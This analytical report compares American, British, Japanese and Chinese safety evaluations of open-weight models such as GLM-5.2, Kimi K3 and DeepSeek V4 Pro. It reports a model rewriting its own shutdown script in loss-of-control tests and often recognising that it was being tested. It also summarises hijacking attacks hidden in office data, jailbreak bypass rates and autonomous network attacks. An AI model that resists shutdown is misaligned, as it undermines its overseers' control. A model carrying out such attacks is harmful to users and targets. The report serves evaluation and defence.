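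The private tests may have revealed a weakness that the public ones missed. In software engineering, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on the public benchmark and by 16 on the private one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another Chinese developer's model. GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the public software tasks but scored 42% on the private PortBench, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Both developers may have trained their models on material similar to the public questions. But PortBench also requires a different kind of work, rewriting a whole program in another language, and the two models may be worse at that.

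The eight-month figure is therefore a reasonable summary of CAISI's particular mix of subjects. V4 Pro came closer than that in mathematics and science, but would probably do worse than the figure suggests on unfamiliar software, compared with the public scores.

### Britain's measure of the gap

UK AISI asked a narrower question, how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before an ability of today's closed models appears in a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months that the institute had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025.

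The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Each task tested a particular skill, at a level from technical novice to expert. In the second, models tried to break into a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack has 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

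The four-month and seven-month figures come from these different tests, so they are not the ends of a margin of error. Comparing them with CAISI's results shows how much the lag depends on what is measured.

| Model | Test | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
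| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The two institutes used largely different tasks and still agree on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which is good evidence for the four-month figure. UK AISI's range fits DeepSeek V4 Pro less well. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking even when new. UK AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost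 track of a long task.

A lag measured in months also does not reflect price. At the developers' advertised rates, one full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would partly make up for V4 Pro's weakness on tasks it sometimes solves, but not on tasks it cannot solve.

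UK AISI warned that its figures did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps it had seen in April 2026 from GPT-5.5 and from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap was probably slightly smaller.

### GLM-5.2's mixed results on security

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it on 17 July, describing the results on safeguards and security as "mixed".

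GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking, where none of the attacks ever succeeded against it. CAISI used HijackEval, its own private test, in which an agent works in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. Testers collected 31 attacks from public sources and combined three places to hide malicious instructions with four things an attacker might want done. For each combination, they found the attack that worked best against the model in practice runs, then used it in new scenarios. This was fairer than using one attack against every model, since each model faced the public attack most likely to defeat it.

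CAISI then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of the search than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the American closed models. The search covered only one attacker's goal and one hiding place, with five runs, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks. CAISI therefore called GLM-5.2 only "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models.

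Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted public attacks well with only the safeguards in its weights, whereas the American models also had their developers' system-level safeguards. The result shows that a Chinese developer could release weights with good resistance to known attacks. It does not show how much more secure GLM-5.2 was than DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI had tested with AgentDojo. An agent that resists public attacks may also still be vulnerable to new ones, as CAISI had found earlier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

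GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. CAISI tested it with 30 such requests, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer, which guards against treating an empty answer as a success. With only 30 requests, one more answer changes the refusal rate by more than three percentage points.

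The refusals did not extend to developing an attack. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task requires the model to build software that exploits a known flaw in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 never refused, over as many as 300 messages per task. CAISI attributes this to the tasks not stating a malicious purpose. Defenders do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, so refusing it every time would hinder them. But criminals can get around a safeguard that depends on a stated malicious purpose by not stating theirs.

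GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. This shows that its refusals were weaker than the American models'. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show whether they would have helped anyone cause harm.

All these tests measured resistance to prompts, not to retraining, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

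Z.ai could check some of these results itself because ExploitBench is public. The hijacking test and both sets of sensitive requests are private, for good reasons, so Z.ai cannot reproduce its best or worst result without CAISI's help. CAISI's assessment does not mention any contact with the company.

### When the American safeguards were on

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It tested hijacking and refusals on the publicly available versions, with the safeguards on. The safeguards were also off in the Kimi K3 test later that month.

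| Test | American closed models | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, capability | system-level safeguards off | none added |
| GLM-5.2, hijacking and refusals | system-level safeguards on | none added |
| Kimi K3, hacking ability | system-level safeguards off | hosting not described |

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the models only with their trained refusals intact.

Each choice suits its purpose, but the results measure different things. The capability tests compare what the developers have built rather than what a criminal can get. The public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may block work that the tested versions carried out, so a Chinese model several months behind in ability may be more useful to an attacker.

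The refusal tests compare complete American products with Chinese model weights alone, and some of the American refusals on biology may have come from filters separate from the models. Running the American models a third way, with safeguards off and the same sensitive questions, would have distinguished refusals by the filters from refusals by the models themselves.

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It wanted to match what a business would get by hosting the models itself, and it warned that tests through the developers' services might give different results, especially on security. Running the models this way also kept the developers from seeing CAISI's private test questions.

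Hosting a model can also introduce errors, and CAISI took some care not to disadvantage GLM-5.2. It used the compressed version that Z.ai appeared to offer its customers and repeated two of Z.ai's published results to check the set-up. In mathematics it used Z.ai's instructions for formatting answers. Scores were 5–10% lower without them.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, when the two institutes could not yet download the model from a public site the way CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2. They say that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of hacking tests, but do not say who hosted the model or whether Moonshot AI took part.

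If the institutes used Moonshot AI's service, any filters there could have affected the scores, and the company could have seen the tests. If they had early access to the weights, Moonshot AI or a partner must have co-operated, which would be an exception to the usual lack of contact.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average over ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, so its other nine attempts must have ended at about step 15 on average. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge. The step numbers therefore understate how far Kimi K3 was behind the American models.

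Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence. The two most reliable American models succeeded six and seven times in ten. But if Kimi K3's true rate is 10%, an attacker who could make 22 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network they used for testing had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the end. Against a real company, the model might fail 21 times before succeeding, which would give security staff many chances to notice the attack.

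Kimi K3 did less well at building attack software. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not manage to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's overall hacking score on CAISI's scale is less certain than other models' scores because it is based only on ExploitBench. Its safeguards, like GLM-5.2's, did not stop it from attempting any of the work.

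Unlike the other tests, this one came while Moonshot AI could still delay releasing the weights, four days before the planned date. Four days is too short to retrain a model, and a result showing the model well behind the frontier gave the company little reason to wait. A more alarming finding at that point would have been worth sending to the company privately before publication. It is unclear from the published assessment whether the institutes told Moonshot AI anything in advance.

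### Different scores for the same model

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment. In a joint assessment of Kimi K3 published six days later, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24%. If both scores have the same margin of error, a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 25. A change in the test settings is a more likely explanation, but UK AISI and CAISI do not mention the earlier score or explain the difference.

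It does not affect the ranking, since Kimi K3 scored 32%. But *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes tests that autumn by Japan's AI Safety Institute in which the wrong settings badly distorted a result. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, scored 3.8% when the institute ran ExploitBench on it, compared with 17.5% for the older model.

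The institute's staff found from the records that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how the test software handled the model's written reasoning between messages. GLM-5.3 then scored 52.1%, compared with 32.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's score rose only to 21.0%. The institute could not say which of the changes had raised the scores.

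| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | – |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | – |
| Z.ai | – | about 54% |
| CAISI, September | – | about 61% |

The last two scores are high partly because of how the testers counted results. CAISI ran each task three times and kept the best result, according to 日本時事新聞, while Japan's institute ran each task once. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes a similar rule, crediting the model with everything it achieved in any of three runs. CAISI's score was still higher than Z.ai's. CAISI had rated DeepSeek V4 Pro below its developer's claims, so its tests do not always err in the same direction.

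If Japan's institute had published its first result, it would have wrongly reassured companies about a model that could build working attack software. The institute found its mistake without Z.ai's help, but only because it checked the records. An evaluator who finds a surprisingly low score could ask the developer whether the settings are right, which is a practical reason for contact even where the two governments distrust each other.

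### GLM-5.3 and the closing gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

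In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3's 61% may not be strictly comparable because of the best-of-three rule, but the two models were close on this benchmark and were released about four months apart. UK AISI had declined to predict the jump that an open-weight model made within weeks of UK AISI's report, at least for this kind of work. Japan's institute cautions that the tasks use known flaws, which GLM-5.3 may have seen in training, and that they test one component without a real browser's other protections.

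Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, also tested the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Simple techniques bypassed these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it gains if businesses and governments worry about open weights. The test also again compares a protected service with a model that lacks such protection. But CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would help develop attacks without being jailbroken, so the finding about GLM-5.3 is easy to believe.

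### A change of tone

NIST's announcement of the 2025 report had a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks" and quoted the Commerce Secretary on American dominance. The later reports read much more like technical documents. CAISI's pages on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 quote no politicians, and the GLM-5.2 assessment qualifies its less certain conclusions with "probably" or "potentially".

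The assessments also include results that favour the Chinese models. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less on most benchmarks, by up to 53%. The first page of the GLM-5.2 assessment lists the model's resistance to hijacking among the main findings. That would give a reader in Beijing more reason to trust the criticism of the model's biology refusals, and Z.ai's engineers could learn from the report what they had done well.

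The assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 omit the political test used on Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI has not explained why. Its instructions did not require it to drop the test, since NIST still lists "malign foreign influence" among the things CAISI should look for in adversaries' systems. Speed may be part of the reason, as CAISI and UK AISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release, when hacking was the more urgent concern.

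Leaving out the political test removed the part of the 2025 report that was hardest to defend as neutral measurement. It also left businesses that use GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro to answer customers in Chinese without a recent government figure for how often the model repeats official positions. In December 2025 there was a real difference in that rate between languages, and a new model could be better or worse.

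Politicians may have kept using the results as before, even though the reports were plainer. According to an anonymous post on the social media app Damus, Lutnick cited the Kimi K3 assessment as proof of American dominance. The post is weak evidence, but such a use would be unsurprising, because any report that ranks American and Chinese models, however carefully worded, gives officials a score to announce.

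## What Chinese developers did after tests were published

Chinese developers seldom replied in public to foreign tests of their models, so any effect has to be inferred from what they released next. Two developers left dated records that outsiders can check. DeepSeek published its own safety tests in September 2025, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Neither company appears to have cited a foreign test as its reason.

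### DeepSeek's own safety tests

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), a team at DeepSeek, published a paper on R1 in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. Its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), contains a detailed safety report. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek came out 13 days later, so it cannot have prompted the safety report. The security firms' jailbreak tests of the previous winter could have, since DeepSeek collected some of the report's scores after them, in April 2025. But the only documented prompt is peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. Those comments came before publication, when DeepSeek had a strong reason to address them.

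The team wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from cybercrime to family ethics, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then added jailbreaks, drawn at random from a collection of 2,232, to the questions and tested the models again. GPT-4o classed each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample.

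DeepSeek tested its models with and without the filter it runs on its own service. The filter checks each request against a list of sensitive terms. V3 then reviews any conversation that matches, and the system decides whether to withdraw the answer. The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies run.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
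|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

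Guo and colleagues call R1 without its filter "relatively unsafe". tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025) repeats the phrase but omits that they put GPT-4o in the same group. The two models were close on plain questions, and the gap of about 36 questions could be chance. Another version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, rates R1's own safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That holds only for plain questions, because with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o or Qwen2.5.

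With its filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than any of the American models, mostly because it refused 87.3% of the questions. DeepSeek wrote both the questions and the filter's rules, so the filter may work less well on questions written by others.

DeepSeek attributes the weakness of open models to the lack of a filter on copies that people run themselves. This explains why the filter helped R1 so much, but not why R1 did far worse than V3 when neither had one. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so the difference must come from later training. In April 2025, an outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, had already found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and noted that R1 had not received extensive safety training.

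R1 also did badly on HarmBench, the public benchmark that Cisco had used in January. Without the filter, it scored 35% for safety on plain requests, while the American models and Qwen2.5 scored between 73% and 84%. DeepSeek blamed the low score on requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. But R1's score rose to 58% when its reasoning was hidden, which suggests that some of the harmful material was only in its reasoning. KELA had criticised R1 for showing users its reasoning.

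DeepSeek gave businesses already running R1 practical help by publishing the full instructions its filter gives to V3 and advising them to build a similar filter. The instructions tell V3 to check that answers comply with local laws and policies, and they treat explaining the significance of cults as a violation. A company outside China would want to rewrite them, and the supplement says developers can.

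*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, which introduces a critical commentary on the *Nature* paper, faults the paper for "limited safety evaluations". For example, the safety report does not cover agent hijacking, the subject of CAISI's main finding that month.

### An old bypass on DeepSeek's own service

Eight months later, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that each of three jailbreaks succeeded on at least 98% of such requests. One of the three, a bypass already public for V4-Pro's predecessor, V3.2, worked on V4-Pro without any changes.

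This comes closest to a direct check on whether DeepSeek acts on published flaws. The bypass was public and specific, and DeepSeek had since trained a new model. It also controlled the service, so it could have blocked the bypass there without retraining. DeepSeek told CERT/CC in March 2025 that it would keep improving its jailbreak protection. The refusals of direct requests are weak evidence of improvement, because a smaller version of R1 had already refused almost all such requests in FAR.AI's tests of early 2025.

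The result is also hard to reconcile with the 4.3% that DeepSeek reported for R1 with its filter on. DeepSeek may run the filter on its chat app but not on the API that FAR.AI used, or it may have changed the filter since. The two tests also differed in how jailbreaks were selected. DeepSeek drew its jailbreaks at random, so they would have included many weak ones, and the average could be low even if a few nearly always worked.

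FAR.AI says its policy is to disclose flaws to developers "when patchable" and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. DeepSeek could patch its own service, though not downloaded copies, so the policy seems to call for a private warning. Struppek and colleagues do not say whether they gave DeepSeek one. If DeepSeek had never heard of the bypass, the fact that it still worked suggests that the company monitored public jailbreaks poorly, not that it chose to ignore them.

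### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and held back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training went on. Axios reported that the company had trained the model on hacking tasks to make it better at finding flaws. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not intended the large improvement in exploiting them.

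During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. On 17 August, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make the threat from hackers much worse. Z.ai kept to its schedule. It released the weights on 28 August, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* confirms. The weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, were available by 27 August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

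Z.ai said it had spent the two weeks on a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT Home's *GLM-5.3* report. KIberblick points out that outsiders cannot judge what the evaluation achieved. Z.ai's model page gives results on 16 benchmarks, none of which measures refusals or resistance to hijacking, and the page mentions no test by a foreign government. A comparison of the model's refusals before and after the two weeks would have shown whether the extra work made a difference.

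*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights. Anthropic's researchers later got past the model's safeguards in most of their attempts. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

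The one restriction the licence adds is that a company that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $10 billion over 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud providers, which could add filters of their own, but it does not stop a criminal from running a private copy.

The delay was still unusual. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public justification for delaying a release of weights. Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it was not neutral, but a single earlier example would disprove the claim.

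On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai also opened a site listing flaws that its models had found in other people's software, 2,436 in total across 269 projects. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) says these included bugs in Android, Windows and macOS. It also names the partners in the work, all of them Chinese, including Tsinghua University and the security firm Qi An Xin. Z.ai had published 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026).

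Embargoes are normal in coordinated disclosure, and many of the affected products are American, so Z.ai was offering American companies the kind of private warning that published tests of Chinese models seldom mention. However, the site covers flaws in ordinary software, and Z.ai does not use it to respond to criticism of its own models.

### Moonshot AI and Alibaba

Neither Moonshot AI nor Alibaba appears to have responded publicly to a foreign test, and neither announced a change that it attributed to one. Moonshot AI had the best opportunity to do either, because the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the model's weights. The assessment did not stop the release, since developers were ranking Kimi K3 among the leading open-weight models by mid-August.

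Even less is documented about Alibaba, partly because KELA's post on Qwen2.5-VL gave no success rate to compare later models with. The best figures for Qwen's safety in this period come from its competitor DeepSeek and cover a text model that KELA did not test.

### Whether foreign tests caused any of this

An improvement that follows a foreign test may have other causes, and each would leave a different pattern.

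| Possible cause | Pattern it would leave |
|---|---|
| A published foreign test | The next version improves on the reported flaw, and by more than untested rivals do |
| Chinese rules | Chinese developers change at about the same time, mainly on the subjects the rules cover |
| Customers | Protection improves most against flaws that harm the buyer |
| General progress | Models improve at a similar pace whether or not anyone has published a test of them |

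The clearest strength CAISI found in a Chinese model was GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks. CAISI had not previously published a report on a Z.ai model, so its earlier reports could have contributed only indirectly. Z.ai's engineers could have read in 2025 that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, then tested their own with the same public tools. But customer demand is at least as good an explanation, because hijacking harms customers. It would also help explain why GLM-5.2 was weaker at refusing dangerous biology questions, which mostly threaten other people.

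Chinese rules are the most likely cause of DeepSeek's filter, because the filter's instructions require compliance with local law. Chinese open-weight developers also faced growing pressure at home. Tech360.tv reports that in the month the *Nature* paper was published, a standards body linked to China's internet regulator warned that releasing weights makes flaws harder to repair and helps criminals train malicious models.

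The timing of Z.ai's delay is consistent with several causes. On 8 July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a change in China's rules might be close. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 followed on 17 July, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. American developers had also begun to restrict access to their best hacking models, so Z.ai may have copied them.

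Z.ai's actions are more informative than their timing. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build attack software in its test. If Z.ai had been acting on that finding, it would probably have reported how often GLM-5.3 refused such work. Instead it reported that the new model scored more than twice as high on the same benchmark. Because that benchmark is public, Z.ai could also measure the danger without CAISI. CAISI's assessment may have made the company more cautious, but the delay is easy to explain without it.

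A dated document, such as a release note that named a foreign test report or an email acknowledging one, would settle some of these questions, as the reviewers' comments do for the *Nature* paper. Without one, an evaluator could estimate a test's effect by comparing the tested developer with an untested rival. Suppose the attack success rate falls from 60% to 20% in the tested developer's next model, and from 55% to 35% in the rival's. The rival's 20-point fall is a rough estimate of what would have happened without the test, so the estimated effect of the test is the other 20 points of the tested developer's 40-point fall. This estimate could be too low, because the rival can read the published report too. It could also be too high, because institutes tend to test prominent developers, which may have more money and more demanding customers and so improve faster anyway.

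An institute could test more clearly whether its warning caused an improvement by privately sending the developer a random half of its attacks and withholding the rest. If the next model resisted the disclosed attacks much better than the withheld ones, the warning would almost certainly be the reason. It would also mean that the developer had mostly blocked the examples it received without fixing the underlying weakness. Similar improvement on both halves would be better for users but would leave the cause largely unclear.

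Testers could already run a simpler check on DeepSeek by trying the old V3.2 bypass on a newer build, V4 Pro-0813. Z.ai's model page lists the build, and its name suggests a date about three months after FAR.AI's report. If the bypass still works, FAR.AI's publication did not get the flaw fixed. If it fails, DeepSeek may have acted on the report, but a general improvement in its training could also explain the result.

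## Chinese evaluations of American models

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the newer build of V4 Pro and compares it with an American model, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, each run one of the two main Chinese programmes that test American and Chinese models together. Both publish in English and name the models they test, so American developers can easily read the results.

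Concordia is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to *Brian Tse*, a profile of its founder by GovAI, a research organisation in Britain. Tse is a GovAI affiliate. He also advises the World AI Conference, China's biggest AI gathering, and is an expert member of the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance.

### How Concordia scores risk

In late 2025 Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers four risks: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Loss of control means a model escapes human direction, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it.

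Concordia scores models separately on capability and safety. Capability tests measure how well a model can do tasks such as solving hacking challenges or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Safety tests measure whether it refuses harmful requests, withstands jailbreaks and answers honestly. A Risk Index combines the two scores, so a capable model with weak safeguards ranks as the most dangerous.

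An index that combines capability and safety can rise even when safeguards improve, so a rise does not prove that a developer has neglected safety. Suppose a simplified index multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety. A model with 50 points for capability and 60 out of 100 for safety would get 50 × 0.40 = 20. If its successor had 75 for capability and 70 for safety, it would get 75 × 0.30 = 22.5, an eighth higher.

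Concordia also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In its first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025, most of these were reasoning models. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe. Cisco had suggested that training R1 to reason compromised its safety, but in Concordia's results, reasoning generally made models more dangerous by making them more capable, without weakening their safeguards.

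### Low risk for GPT and Claude, but not for Grok

The first report found that the highest Risk Index of any model had risen within a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. This maximum covers every model released so far, so it can never fall, and one careless release can raise it even if every other developer improves.

The trends for individual model families are more informative.

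| Model family | Developer's country | Trend in the Risk Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) | United States | Low throughout, for all four risks |
| Grok (xAI) | United States | Sharp rise for loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), MiniMax | China | Early peak, then a decline for cyber offence, biology and chemistry |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | China | Steep rise for biology |

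A Chinese organisation gave its best marks to two American developers and one of its worst to a third. This supports the objection that CAISI, which left out Grok, did not compare DeepSeek with American AI as a whole.

The decline in risk across three Chinese model families also offers some evidence on whether foreign tests make developers improve. By then, foreign testers had published results on DeepSeek and Alibaba models, but MiniMax had attracted much less attention. MiniMax's risk fell in the same way, which fits general progress or pressure within China better than a response to foreign criticism.

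GPT and Claude scored low because of their safeguards, not a lack of ability. In a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for safety, and a fifth of all models scored below 60. On tests of ability, GPT-5 scored 71.5 on questions about DNA and protein sequences, for which the human standard is 79, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than experts at planning cloning experiments.

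Many models across the industry did poorly at refusing harmful biology requests. On one set of prompts, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the requests. On another, only 15% did, and 35% refused less than a fifth. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall but notably less safe on biology, where CAISI later also found GLM-5.2 weaker than its American competitors.

Part of that difference may come from filters. Concordia could test GPT-5 and Claude only with whatever protections their developers had added, which favours the American companies. CAISI's comparisons of refusals had the same limitation.

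### The 2026 editions

On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the first-quarter report under a headline about risk trends "splitting apart". Safeguards against misuse had improved, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

One plausible reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect harmful requests and teach the model to refuse them, and a customer or regulator can quickly check the result. Loss of control can occur during an ordinary task, when the model deceives its user or gets around a restriction, so there is no obvious kind of input for it to refuse.

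Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. In August its newsletter reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That is a far bigger increase than the 17% to 50% in the first report, but some of it may come from changes to the tests or scoring in the new version. The index can also rise despite better safeguards against misuse, as in the example above, if the models' abilities grow faster.

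### An assessment that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro-0813, though it had not replied publicly to CAISI's evaluation. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. It says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. DeepSeek's silence towards foreign testers therefore does not mean it is uninterested in outside testing.

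The assessment covers the platform's four risks and harmful manipulation. Concordia compared V4 Pro-0813 with the previous build and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro-0813 had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas, and that its safety had improved substantially since the previous build.

CAISI had also placed an earlier version of V4 Pro behind the American frontier. That result reflects badly on DeepSeek in CAISI's comparison of performance, but it is reassuring in Concordia's assessment of danger, so DeepSeek had little reason to mind Concordia's finding. Concordia's less flattering findings are better evidence of its independence.

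V4 Pro-0813's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk, under jailbreaks that adapted to its answers. Added guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. This makes it more likely that filters explain some of the American models' advantage on biology in CAISI's tests, but how much cannot be determined from one DeepSeek model's gain.

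In some of the loss-of-control tests, the model could rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so in 40% of those cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia warns that the model often recognised these tests as tests. The true rate could therefore be higher, if the model behaved better than it would in use, or lower, if it treated the shutdown as a puzzle to solve.

Concordia tested the same model with and without guardrails, which shows how much protection a business loses by running the weights without them. CAISI's comparisons do not measure this. The unguarded model broke safety rules much more often than the guarded service, which was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Concordia could not run this comparison on GPT 5.6 Sol because only OpenAI can remove that model's filters.

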